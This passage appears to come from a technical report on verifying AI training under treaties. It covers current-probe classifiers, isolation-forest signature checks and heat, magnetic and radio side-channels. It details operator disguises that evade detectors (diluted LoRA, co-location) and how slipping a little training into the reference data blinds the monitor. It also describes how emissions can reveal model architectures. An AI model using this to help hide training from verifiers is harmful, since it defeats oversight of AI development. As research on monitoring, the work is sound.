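The classifier was a pair of random forests, the same type of model that Rahman and Tajdari used on counter readings. The first forest separated AI work from other computing, and the second separated training from inference. Both used 30 features of each recording. Twenty-two described how the fluctuations were distributed across frequencies, such as the share in each of 14 bands. The other eight described the envelope, including how regularly it repeated and how much of the recording was quiet. None of the features depended on the absolute size of the current, so small errors from the coil's position should have little effect.

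To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until they had tested it on every group. They repeated this with different groupings. On average, the classifier labelled 97% of recordings correctly.

Accuracy can flatter a classifier when one class dominates. Here, 510 of the 930 recordings were training, so labelling everything as training would already score 55%. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also reported a macro-averaged F1 score. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of recordings given that label that really belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that received the label):

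F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The macro average gives the three classes' scores equal weight. A classifier that called everything training would score only 0.24. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier scored 0.955, slightly below its accuracy, which suggests it made relatively more mistakes on the two smaller classes, inference and non-AI work. Some of those mistakes would be false alarms, in which it labeled other work as training.

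When Kimpson reanalysed the published recordings with 25 similar features and a sampling rate about fifty times lower, accuracy fell to 91%, nearly tripling the error rate, and macro F1 fell to 0.891. Gargiulo and Kulp had reached about 95% accuracy at a slightly lower sampling rate than Kimpson's, so the rate alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The choice of features and other processing details seem to matter too.

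### The mark of an optimiser update

The current fluctuates with fairly even strength during the forward and backward passes. During the update, which is limited by memory speed, the fluctuations are weaker and have a different mix of frequencies.

This phase is short, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model with 14 billion weights keeps all its numbers at 16-bit precision and is trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser that stores two running statistics per weight. For each weight, the chip reads four numbers (the weight, its gradient and the two statistics) and writes three back. That comes to 14 bytes per weight, or 196 GB for the whole model. An H200's memory can move 4.8 TB a second, so the update would take at least 40 milliseconds. In the experiment, a cycle of two small batches and one update took 1.24 seconds for Qwen3-14B, a model of this size. The update would be about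 3% of that cycle, yet Gargiulo and Kulp found it the most recognisable part of training.

Detecting something this short doesn't require millions of samples a second. More than 98% of the power in the fluctuations lay below 20,000 cycles a second in every phase, and the phases differed most below 200. Kimpson similarly found that 99.3% of the variation in a training recording lay below 20,000 cycles a second. Reducing Gargiulo and Kulp's sampling rate to about 38,000 a second left accuracy at 94.6%. Accuracy was 92.1% at twice that rate, so differences of two or three percentage points between rates are probably noise. At two bytes per sample, the lower rate would reduce the data from one probe from about 1.7 TB a day to 6.6 GB.

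### Four disguises and their costs

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to make training look like inference, as an operator might. They tested four types of disguise on all 17 models and made ten recordings of each combination, 680 in total. Chunking splits the optimiser update into small portions separated by inference. Throttling slows the work down. Dilution mixes real training steps with decoy inference, and diluted LoRA does the same with LoRA's much smaller updates.

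They measured the throughput loss on four of the models as the drop in real training tokens per second compared with openly fine-tuning the same model in full.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on ordinary work only | Detected after adding the other three disguises to its training data | Throughput cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% | None |
| Chunked update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
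| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added test for the dip | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals for the average across the 17 models, so the 48–88% for diluted LoRA means that the average is quite uncertain, not that the worst model had a rate of 48%. The cost ranges run from the lowest to the highest value among the four measured models.

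Chunking was the worst option for the operator because it slowed training by at least 28% and even the classifier trained only on ordinary work detected it every time. Throttling and dilution sometimes escaped that classifier but almost never escaped the retrained, or "hardened", one.

The result for dilution probably owes something to its similarity to diluted LoRA, which was still in the training data when Gargiulo and Kulp left dilution out. Yet diluted LoRA remained hard to detect when it was left out and dilution was kept in. In a further test, they trained the classifier on all four disguises but left out the model being tested. Detection then rose to 86–100% for diluted LoRA and was 100% for the other three. An unfamiliar disguise was therefore a bigger problem than an unfamiliar model. They did not test both at once, although a verifier could easily face that combination.

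In Kimpson's later recordings, the hardened classifier labelled all the permitted prefill as training. Some of its extra sensitivity may therefore come with more false alarms for honest operators.

### A separate test for the dip

Diluted LoRA is hard to detect because the update takes up only about 1% of the five-second recording. The classifier's features describe the whole recording, so such a short event barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a test for a single update, regardless of how much inference surrounds it.

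The test compares the quietest moment with the typical level. If *e* is the strength of the fluctuations in each half-millisecond slice, and *ē* is its running average over 20 milliseconds, the depth of the deepest dip is

depth = 1 − min(*ē*) / median(*e*).

In an even recording, the depth is close to 0. If the quietest 20 milliseconds have a third of the usual strength, the depth is 0.67. Recordings of diluted LoRA had a median depth of about 0.68. The classifier's threshold for calling a dip an update was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the version.

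The signal is quiet when the chip is idle too, so the depth of a dip alone cannot distinguish an update from a pause. The test also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to lie below 10,000 cycles a second. Updates meet this condition, whereas an idle chip mainly produces high-frequency noise and a tone at 500,000 cycles a second. If a recording passes both parts of the test, the software changes its label from inference to training.

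The slower sampling that worked well on ordinary recordings may not be enough for this step. At 38,000 samples a second, a probe could not properly measure the tone or most of the high-frequency noise that distinguish an idle chip from one running an update. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the lower rates only on the 930 ordinary recordings, without the disguises.

The researchers set the threshold so that the test relabelled none of the ordinary inference or non-AI recordings. The test therefore could not add false alarms on those recordings, but it might on new ones. When they set the threshold on some of the ordinary recordings and checked it on the rest, the test raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points in two versions of the classifier. At one decision every five seconds, even a 0.6-point increase would add about 100 false flags per chip per day.

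Gargiulo and Kulp designed the test behind the 98–100% detection rate after finding that their classifier missed diluted LoRA. The result therefore shows that a known weakness could be repaired, but not how the detector would handle new ways of disguising training.

### What the costs mean for an operator

Losing 28% of throughput makes a training run take about 1.4 times as long, and losing 69% makes it take 3.3 times as long. A 90-day run would last about 125 days in the first case and 293 in the second. All the measured losses exceed the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could accept. According to *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, such losses could deter a company seeking profit but probably would not stop someone planning catastrophic misuse, who might be willing to pay and wait.

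The slowdown figures for diluted LoRA vary so widely partly because Gargiulo and Kulp measured them against full fine-tuning. Undisguised LoRA usually runs much faster than full fine-tuning, so the slowdown would be greater if measured against undisguised LoRA. The lowest figure, 34%, comes from GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture-of-experts model. Full fine-tuning of such a model has to update every expert even though each token uses only a few. That probably makes the baseline slow and the slowdown from the disguise look smaller.

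The figures count the inserted inference as wasted, but an operator with real users could serve them during that time and lose less. LoRA may increase the loss, because it restricts which weights can change, so a model may need more training to reach the same quality, or never reach it. Gargiulo and Kulp mention this restriction but measured only speed, so it is unknown how much their most effective disguise impairs learning.

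### What one chip cannot show

Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the number of small batches for gradient accumulation so that a whole cycle would fit in five seconds. A five-second recording of a real run may miss the update. About one recording in five would miss it with the 6.2-second iterations that Scher and Thiergart estimated for Llama 3.1 405B. Taking several recordings at random times would largely solve this problem for steady training, but not for a chip that updates its weights only occasionally, as in reinforcement learning.

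Training across many chips is a harder problem. In the experiment, one GPU held the whole model and made the whole update. In large runs, developers often divide the weights and the optimiser's statistics among many chips, and each chip updates only its own share. If a hundred chips split the 40-millisecond update, each would finish in about 0.4 milliseconds. The dip test averages over 20 milliseconds and would probably miss such a short update.

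Large training runs also exchange gradients between machines, which the experiment did not include. While a chip waits for data, its current may stay low for much longer than during an update. A detector could use these long pauses as another sign of training, or they could resemble the pauses of an idle chip, which the dip test is designed to ignore. Recordings from a single GPU cannot show which effect would dominate.

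The results also come from one physical card. Gargiulo and Kulp are encouraged by the counter-based classifier, which Rahman and Tajdari found worked well on GPU models left out of its training data. That makes it reasonable to expect training to produce similar patterns on other chips. But Rahman and Tajdari needed recordings from a variety of hardware to get that result, and no comparable collection of probe recordings exists.

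Finally, the disguises were fixed in advance, whereas Rahman and Tajdari, in their last round, adjusted theirs after seeing which recordings the detector caught. A state that had agreed to the detector could do the same. The LessWrong essay suggests publishing the detection method but keeping the timing of each measurement secret. This would stop an operator from pausing training whenever a recording was due, but it would not help against a disguise that runs all the time.

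### Compared with the chip's own counters

Gargiulo and Kulp argue that the probe's higher sampling rate allows detection in a five-second window, instead of the 15 to 60 seconds they attribute to the counter study. The difference is smaller than that, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was also 98% accurate with five-second windows. But that figure includes familiar disguises, so it doesn't show that counters would work as quickly on an unfamiliar one. Software that reads the counters once a second gets five values from each in that window, and a 40-millisecond update can easily fall between readings, whereas the probe takes nearly 50 million samples in the same time.

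The detection rates are also harder to compare than they seem. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with a mean of 98.2% for the counters across all types of disguise, but the comparable mean, for disguises left out of the training data, was 92.2%. For the hardest case, the rates were 43% with counters and 48–88% with the probe before the dip test. But the 43% came from LoRA training designed to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, so the probe had an easier test.

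The probe's clearer advantage is that its readings are harder to falsify. Falsifying counters need not slow training, but misleading a sealed probe requires changing the work itself, which has the drawbacks described above. The seal is essential because someone who could reach the probe might move it to another cable or feed it a recorded signal. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore expect probes to need tamper-resistant hardware, their own regulations and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the authority. Reading counters does not require this physical access.

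Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for a follow-up to the counter study, lists a coil at $150. At that price, coils for a million GPUs would cost $150 million. Inspectors and the equipment to digitise and protect the signals would add to the cost.

An operator may also object that a fast probe could reveal too much. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical*, another LessWrong essay, warns that physical signals can expose sensitive information about a model, and notes that researchers have already reconstructed model architectures from electromagnetic leakage. A treaty could reduce this risk by limiting the probe's sampling rate, but a strict limit might remove the high frequencies that the dip test needs.

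## Comparing a chip's current with the operator's declared work

Rahman and Tajdari built classifiers to recognise training, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, and both teams got their worst results on disguises that were missing from the classifier's examples. A verifier can avoid this problem if an agreement requires the operator to declare every workload, because it then only has to check whether a chip is running the declared work. Anything else departs from the declaration, whether or not it is training. The fingerprints of boundary traffic that Cankaya and colleagues propose serve the same purpose.

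Scher and Thiergart suggested checking declared work against physical signals, an approach now known as a signature check. They doubted that an ordinary classifier would work between rival states, because the verifier would have to train it on its own chips, while the other country might use different chips, software and model designs. In their proposal, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are running a permitted workload, and record its signals, such as power draw and network traffic. Afterwards they compare new readings with these recordings and no longer need to see the code. To hide training, an operator then has to imitate one of a few known workloads on the same chips, which should be harder than looking unlike training.

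Even temporary access to code is a lot to ask of a rival. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their home country until what they have seen is out of date. The inspectors would not have to see sensitive data, because a chip's signals should depend little on what users ask. Signals recorded while a model answers questions about sports should also match those from the same model working on cybersecurity.

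### How an isolation forest works

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with a sensor outside the chip, and ran one on a single H200 using the same type of current probe as Gargiulo and Kulp. The check uses an isolation forest, a method that learns only from normal examples and measures how much a new example differs from them.

Each five-second window of current becomes a point described by 25 features. To build a tree, the software picks a random feature, then splits the recordings into two groups at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest. It splits each group again in the same way until the recordings are separate or the tree reaches a set depth. A recording in the middle of a dense cluster takes many splits to separate from its neighbours, and an unusual one takes few. An illustration in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and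 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows twelve splits for an ordinary point and four for an anomaly.

One random tree is unreliable, so the forest averages many of them, 500 in Kimpson's case. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on a newer variant, describes how the method turns the average number of cuts, E[*h*(*x*)], into a score for a window *x*. In its standard form the score is

*s*(*x*) = 2^(−E[*h*(*x*)] / *c*),

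where *c* is the number of cuts expected on average for a tree of that size. A window that takes exactly *c* cuts scores 0.5, and one that separates almost at once scores close to 1. With 256 recordings per tree, the default in the software Kimpson used, *c* is about 10.2. Kimpson's threshold of 0.629 then corresponds to about 6.9 cuts.

All the cuts lie within the range of the permitted recordings, so a window far outside that range ends up on the same outer branches as one just outside it and gets a similar score. The forest can show that a window is unusual, but it gives little indication of how unusual it is or in what way.

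### The recordings and the disguises

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. All the AI runs used a language model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

The verifier's recordings of declared work, called the reference, contained no training and had two parts. Kimpson built the trees from the first part, the fit, which held 680 windows of decode, prefill and idling. The second part, the threshold set, held 340 windows from another day, half decode and half idling. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of these windows exceeded.

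The experiment covered five types of disguise. In time-sharing, the chip alternates between training and declared inference. In co-location, training runs as a second program alongside the inference and uses capacity the inference leaves free. Jitter and padding change the timing of training steps, and a power cap lowers the chip's power limit. Kimpson did not report how much each disguise slowed training.

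### Detection and delay

The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of the windows in each of the other four groups, even though its training data included no examples from any of the five.

To test the check as a continuous monitor, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of time-shared training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in a day of declared inference. The recording cut four of them short. Kimpson counted the other 188 as caught, including 47 in which an alarm was already active when the episode began. For the remaining 141, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The delay can be shorter than one five-second window because the monitor starts a new window every second, and a window may look unfamiliar even if only its last part contains training.

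These results have a thin margin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training windows between 0.66 and 0.71. One of the three co-located runs came closest to declared work, with a lowest score of 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the threshold recordings to see how much chance had affected the result, the threshold rose as high as 0.641, which is 0.017 below that score. An operator who adjusted a disguise after studying the detector might close such a gap, but Kimpson did not test that. The experiment also left out diluted LoRA, the disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, so the two studies' detection rates are not comparable.

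The model's small size may also have made the task easier. The earlier arithmetic for a 14-billion-parameter model implies that the memory traffic for updating 168 million weights takes well under a millisecond, so a five-second window can hold many complete iterations. A frontier run may need more than five seconds for one iteration, so some windows could consist largely of the forward pass, which resembles prefill, a declared workload.

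### Counting false alarms

On the test day, the monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm came during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The chip was actively serving for only 28.5 minutes, all of it decode. The monitor raised no alarms during serving, but in so short a time that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The test day included no prefill, so the false-alarm rate for prefill on new recordings is unknown.

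A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so the 0.6% false-alarm rate per window for decode would mean about 104 false flags per chip per day. An alarm requires three flags in five windows. If windows did not overlap and flags fell at random, the chance of that would be about 10 × 0.006³, or 2 in a million, and a chip would raise a false alarm roughly once a month. A site with 100,000 chips would still get several thousand false alarms a day.

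But Kimpson recorded decode in five runs of 170 windows each, and the check flagged only the first window of each run. The 0.6% therefore reflects start-up rather than random false alarms, and a chip that served steadily all day might produce one flag instead of 104. On the other hand, the windows in Kimpson's monitor overlap, so a single brief disturbance can fall into five of them and set off an alarm. Requiring three flags also does not protect against a lasting change, such as new serving software, that makes every window look unfamiliar.

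Idling was less predictable than decode. The check flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day but 9% of those recorded a day later for the threshold set. The recording equipment may be partly responsible. It had no filter to remove frequencies too high for its sampling rate, and these appear in a recording as lower frequencies. In an idle chip, whose current is small, this false signal could be up to 13 times as strong as the real one.

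### Earlier classifiers on the same recordings

Kimpson also applied several classifiers to the new recordings. Two were versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, rebuilt from their published data. One was the "genuine" version, trained only on ordinary work, and the other was the hardened version. Neither included the separate test for the dip. Kimpson trained a third, the replica, on 300 new recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design but came from the same chip and probe as the rest of the experiment. A fourth was trained on examples of the declared work, open training and every disguise except the one under test.

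| Detector | Hardest co-located run: windows detected | Declared prefill: windows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier with examples of the declared work | 100% | 4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, genuine | 0% | 2.4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, hardened | 100% | 100% |
| Replica | 0.6% | 100% |

The hardened classifier caught all the hidden training in the three co-located runs, but it also labelled every window of declared prefill as training. A verifier who relied on it would accuse any operator with dedicated prefill servers. The genuine version labelled almost none of the prefill as training, but it missed all the hidden training in the hardest run. The verifier could not have predicted from either version's training data which mistake to expect.

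The failure on prefill is surprising, because Gargiulo and Kulp's own inference recordings were also forward passes over whole sequences. Their models were much larger, and their equipment sampled and filtered the signal differently. But the difference in equipment cannot fully explain the failure, since the replica failed in the same way on recordings from Kimpson's own set-up.

The top two rows of the table look much better partly because both detectors had learned from the same prefill recording they were tested on. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the signature check flagged all of it as well. So the comparison gives little reason to think a signature check is inherently better at judging unfamiliar inference. Its advantage is that the operator has to declare the work in advance, which gives the verifier a chance to record it.

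### When the reference is wrong

Inspectors might forget to record a declared workload, or the operator might secretly train during the recording. Kimpson tried both kinds of error.

| Reference | Training detected | Effect on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All co-located windows; all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode only, in both parts | All co-located windows | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
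| Decode only in the fit, decode and idling in the threshold set | No co-located windows; none of the 188 episodes | No alarms |
| Complete, but training makes up 5% of the threshold set | None of the hardest co-located run; over 99% of undisguised training | Fewer flags than before |
| Complete, but training makes up 7% of the fit | No full fine-tuning, even undisguised; all LoRA | No extra flags |

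A workload missing from both parts causes what Kimpson calls a loud failure. The monitor raises alarms almost constantly while that workload runs, which makes it useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

The other failures give no warning. If idling is in the threshold set but not in the fit, which can happen by honest mistake, the trees give it high scores because it is unusual to them. The threshold then has to rise to 0.786 for most of the threshold set to pass, and at that level hidden training passes too. The monitor still raises as few alarms on declared decode as a working one.

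Training in the threshold set has the same effect. The threshold is the score that 5% of the set exceeds, so it rises into the range of the training scores once about 5% of the windows are training. Kimpson reached that point by adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the original 340. If training is in the data used to fit the trees, they treat it as normal and give it low scores. Full fine-tuning was hidden when training made up 7% of that data, but LoRA was not. Training had to make up 60% to hide the hardest co-located run completely.

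### Protecting the reference

The most important safeguard is for inspectors to witness the recording and make sure that the chip runs nothing else. Kimpson's experiment did not test this step, which may be the hardest, because the experimenter made the reference recordings honestly. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors could struggle to be confident that the chips are running the code they were shown. A classifier could in principle screen the recordings for training, but the hardened classifier would have rejected every honest recording of prefill.

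Recording over several days also helps. When Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of a single decode run, they flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% from the rest of the same run. The full reference, which drew on several days, accepted decode throughout the five-day experiment. Under a treaty, signatures would have to stay stable for much longer, or inspectors would have to return often.

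The verifier should also run known training on the monitored chip from time to time and check that the alarm goes off. The monitor fitted without idling flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, so one such test would have exposed the problem. But with a little training in the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the hardest co-located run. Test runs therefore have to resemble declared work as closely as an operator's hidden training might. This makes the method somewhat less appealing, because the verifier can build the detector without disguised training but still has to think of good disguises to test it.

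Finally, the verifier can hold back recordings of some declared work and check how the monitor responds to them. A workload missing from the reference should cause alarms, unless another error has already raised the threshold.

### Templates for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector has to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning its design. Yan and Glaser describe two approaches in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An attribute check looks for properties that any warhead should have, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation with a template recorded from a warhead that the inspectors accept as real. Looking for general signs of training is like an attribute check, and the signature check is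 like a template check.

Template checks have worked in practice with very little data. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that identifies warhead components from gamma radiation using only 16 numbers. It is based on a system that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers.

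According to Yan and Glaser, specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes, and best suited to checking many items of the same type. That would fit AI clusters if Scher and Thiergart are right that a large share of chips will serve a small number of popular models. But serving software changes more often than a warhead design, which stays the same for years, and each new type of workload would need another witnessed recording. *ShadowScope* (2025), a paper on detecting tampering with GPU programs, describes existing checks against a recorded "golden model" as fragile, easily disrupted by interference and hard to extend to varied workloads.

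The signature check's main weakness, as with warhead templates, is the difficulty of establishing that the reference is genuine. Yan and Glaser call this the most fundamental challenge for warheads, where the reference is known as the "golden warhead". One solution is to choose the golden warhead at random from the weapons deployed on missiles, since a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence. A verifier could likewise choose at random which working chips to record, and when. This would help less than it does with warheads, because an operator may have been running hidden training alongside inference on those chips all along. Inspectors would still need to establish what else each chip was doing.

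### What an alarm does not prove

An alarm from the signature check means only that the chip's current did not look like the declared work. It doesn't show that the chip was training, and a higher score doesn't make training more likely. Non-AI programs such as plain matrix multiplication scored in the same range as training, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time they ran. Those alarms were correct, since nobody had declared the programs.

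An alarm also doesn't show that a model learned anything. In one test, Kimpson ran training that calculated every update and then discarded it, and the check still flagged every window.

Nuclear inspectors treat unexplained findings as a reason to investigate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from diverting nuclear material or misusing a facility. Its examples include unreported changes to how a facility operates and questions that remain open after follow-up. An alarm about a chip could similarly come from a software update that the operator forgot to declare. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors review the code, then either report a violation or add the new workload to the reference. They leave open how much access inspectors should get after an alarm and how often inspectors could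 demand it, which would matter a great deal if false alarms were common.

The absence of alarms is also limited evidence. The monitor's reference may be faulty, and even with a correct reference, the monitor can only confirm what kind of work a chip is doing, not how the operator uses the output.

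## Heat, magnetic fields and other emissions

A current probe has to go around each chip's power cable, but a verifier could measure the chips' heat, magnetic fields, radio waves and sound without touching the server. Kimpson and colleagues measured only power and left these other signals to future work. Security researchers ran most of the experiments on magnetic and radio emissions, trying to steal a model's design or catch hidden cryptocurrency mining. They did not compare training with inference, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether these emissions can distinguish the two.

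### How quickly heat follows the work

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so over a long period heat shows the same thing as average power. Over short periods it shows much less, because the chip, the metal around it and the coolant take time to warm up. The simplest model treats them as one object with heat capacity C (the energy that warms it by one degree), which loses heat through a thermal resistance R (in degrees per watt). After a change in power, the temperature covers about 63% of the way to its new level in a time τ = RC, called the time constant. If the power swings smoothly *f* times a second, the temperature swings by only

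1/√(1 + (2π*f*τ)²)

of the amount that a very slow swing of the same size would produce.

For a training cycle that repeats once a second and a time constant of 60 seconds, this comes to about 1/377. Suppose a rack at full power warms its coolant by 10 °C. A 30% drop in power during the communication phase would reduce that warming by 3 °C if it lasted, but in a one-second cycle the coolant's temperature would change by only about a hundredth of a degree. Ordinary changes in pump speed or weather are likely to have a larger effect.

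The 60-second figure is illustrative, not measured. A chip and the metal plate that cools it should respond faster, and a building's air or water supply should respond more slowly. The table shows how much of a swing would remain for three assumed time constants.

| Pattern | Length of one cycle | τ = 5 seconds | τ = 60 seconds | τ = 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training iteration | 1 second | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
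| Iteration in Scher and Thiergart's Llama example | 6.2 seconds | 19% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on shared chips | 2–3.5 minutes | 97–99% | 30–49% | 3–6% |
| Daily change in user demand | 24 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Heat usually passes through several such stages on its way out of a building, and their effects multiply. Two separate 60-second stages would reduce the amplitude of a one-second cycle about 142,000-fold.

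Longer pauses show up more clearly in the temperature. A pause of length *t* lowers the temperature by 1 − e^(−*t*/τ) of the amount that a permanent stop would. With a time constant τ of 60 seconds, the 70 seconds that Covenant-72B's islands spent exchanging updates would produce 69% of the full drop, and INTELLECT-1's eight-minute pauses would produce nearly all of it. A five-second pause would produce only 8%.

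A heat sensor could therefore record daily load and long pauses, but not iterations or optimiser updates. As with power readings, neither pattern is reliable evidence of training. The weather also adds a daily cycle. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The temperature sensor inside the chip responds much faster than the coolant, but its readings come through the operator's software. These conclusions follow from simple physics and still need checking against time constants measured on liquid-cooled racks.

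### Heat as a check on the power meter

Heat may be more useful for checking a power meter. An operator could bring in electricity through hidden cables or unmetered generators, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the metered power with a site's cooling equipment and heat output. In a water-cooled rack, the heat removed is the flow of water multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. Water flowing at two litres a second and warming by 15 °C carries away about 126 kilowatts. If the rack's sealed meter showed only 100 kilowatts, the other 26 would have come from a supply the meter did not cover.

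The slow response matters little here, because a hidden supply would have to run for weeks to support a large training run. But the comparison would only reveal undeclared power, not how the chips used it. The verifier would also need to trust the flow and temperature sensors as much as the meter.

Measuring heat from a distance is harder. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as one of the less robust supplements to their main methods. An infrared camera above a data centre records the temperature of roofs and cooling equipment, which depends on the cooling method as well as the power the site draws. Evaporative systems use about 1,800 to 2,900 litres of water per megawatt each hour, and much of the heat leaves in the vapour instead of warming a visible surface. Other sites use chillers and need little water, so two sites with the same load could look quite different in infrared.

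Timing is a further limit, because a satellite that passes once a day takes too few readings to follow even the daily cycle. A camera on an aircraft or a nearby mast could record for longer, but the building would still smooth out fast changes in heat. Thermal images are therefore better suited to finding an undeclared data centre, or noticing that a supposedly idle one is running, than to identifying its workload. Testing this would require images of sites with known workloads.

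### Magnetic fields near the power cable

The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp used is a magnetic sensor that has to enclose the wires. Other magnetic sensors only have to be close to them. At a distance *r* from a long straight wire carrying a current I, the field is

B = μ₀I/(2π*r*),

where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. A current of 30 amperes produces about 600 microteslas at 1 centimetre and 24 at 25 centimetres, compared with roughly 50 for the Earth's own field. In a real cable, the current returning through neighbouring wires cancels part of this, so the field fades faster with distance.

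In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second while the GPU ran inference. A GPU runs a neural network as a sequence of operations and idles briefly between them, which causes sharp drops in the cable's magnetic field. The team used one neural network to label each reading with its operation and others to estimate the size of each layer. They then used optimisation to adjust the sizes so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

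Maia and colleagues' method labelled operations with 96.8% accuracy on one GPU. It recovered the exact sequence for 40 of 64 test networks. Most of its mistakes were on rare, brief operations, which matter less for recognising the kind of work. When they trained it on one GPU and tested it on another of the same model, accuracy was still about 94.5%. But they kept the software versions the same, because an upgrade can change the signal.

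The same type of sensor can work from outside the computer's case if the pattern is simple enough. In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) used one to detect malware that mines cryptocurrency. Mining repeats the same calculation, a hash, millions of times a second. The GPU computes the hashes in large batches, and each batch produces a peak in the current. One GPU in the study calculated 33 million hashes a second in batches of about 22,400, which gives 1,473 peaks a second. The researchers could estimate this frequency from a GPU's published specifications and look for it in the magnetic field.

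Across 14 GPU models, the detector caught an average of 98.6% of one-second mining recordings, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.69% on any model. It worked up to about 24 centimetres from a metal case and 28 centimetres from a plastic one. In a room with more than 30 servers, it still caught 97.4% and raised no false alarms. The permitted work included 13 deep-learning training tasks, but the listed categories did not include inference. The study therefore shows that the detector rarely mistakes training for mining, but leaves open whether this method can distinguish training from inference.

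Mining is also easier to detect than training. A verifier could not calculate the frequency of an unknown training run in advance from the GPU's specifications. Mining's frequency comes from the way a GPU schedules identical calculations, so adding random delays to them hardly affected detection. But running two mining programs at once lowered the detection rate to 70.6%, and running demanding graphics programs in the background lowered it below 50%. A detector built on one GPU model caught an average of 83.3% of mining on the other 13 models, and only 49% on the worst.

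### Radio signals from several metres away

Magnetic fields from a cable fade quickly with distance, but GPUs also emit radio waves that travel further. Parts such as memory clocks and voltage regulators produce steady radio signals, and activity in the GPU's memory changes the strength of these signals, much as speech does in an AM radio broadcast. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an antenna tuned to 5 gigahertz to reconstruct neural networks from these changes.

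Electromagnetic emissions from five consumer GPUs running inference were enough to identify layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%. In distance tests on one of the GPUs, layer accuracy was above 86% at 5 metres but fell to 42.3% at 7 metres. With the antenna in the next room behind concrete, layer accuracy was still 96.1%. In a preliminary experiment, a larger dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres.

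These distances would not carry over directly to a data centre. The experiments used one GPU at a time, whereas a server hall contains thousands of similar chips emitting at similar frequencies. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of GPUs that share a model, but have not tried it. A busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer reduced layer accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Accuracy averaged only 70.5% when the method was trained on signals from one generation of GPU and tested on another.

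Another obstacle is that a metal enclosure would stop this kind of long-range leakage, as Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) note in *Kraken*. Scher and Thiergart propose metal cages around groups of chips to prevent hidden radio links, but these cages would also keep the chips' emissions from reaching an antenna outside. A verifier who wanted both safeguards would have to put an antenna inside each cage, where it would pick up signals from all the chips at once.

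Horvath and colleagues recorded emissions from one consumer GPU running a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, from 25 centimetres away and from a metre away through glass. The recordings showed one pass through the model for each generated token, so an observer could count the tokens. The first token took longer than the rest. Larger batches made each pass longer.

Detecting decode clearly could help a verifier recognise inference, and an antenna might also pick up the memory traffic of optimiser updates. But decode uses memory heavily too, so the update might stand out less in radio signals than in the supply current. Recordings of training and inference on the same GPU would show whether it does, but both radio studies recorded only inference.

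### Reading a chip's clock

An antenna might also measure how fast a chip is running. A processor's clock is a regular electrical signal that sets the pace of its work, and some of that signal escapes as radio waves at the same frequency. The clock speed would help a verifier who already measures power, because it is a rough guide to the chip's voltage, which narrows the range of energy each operation could have used.

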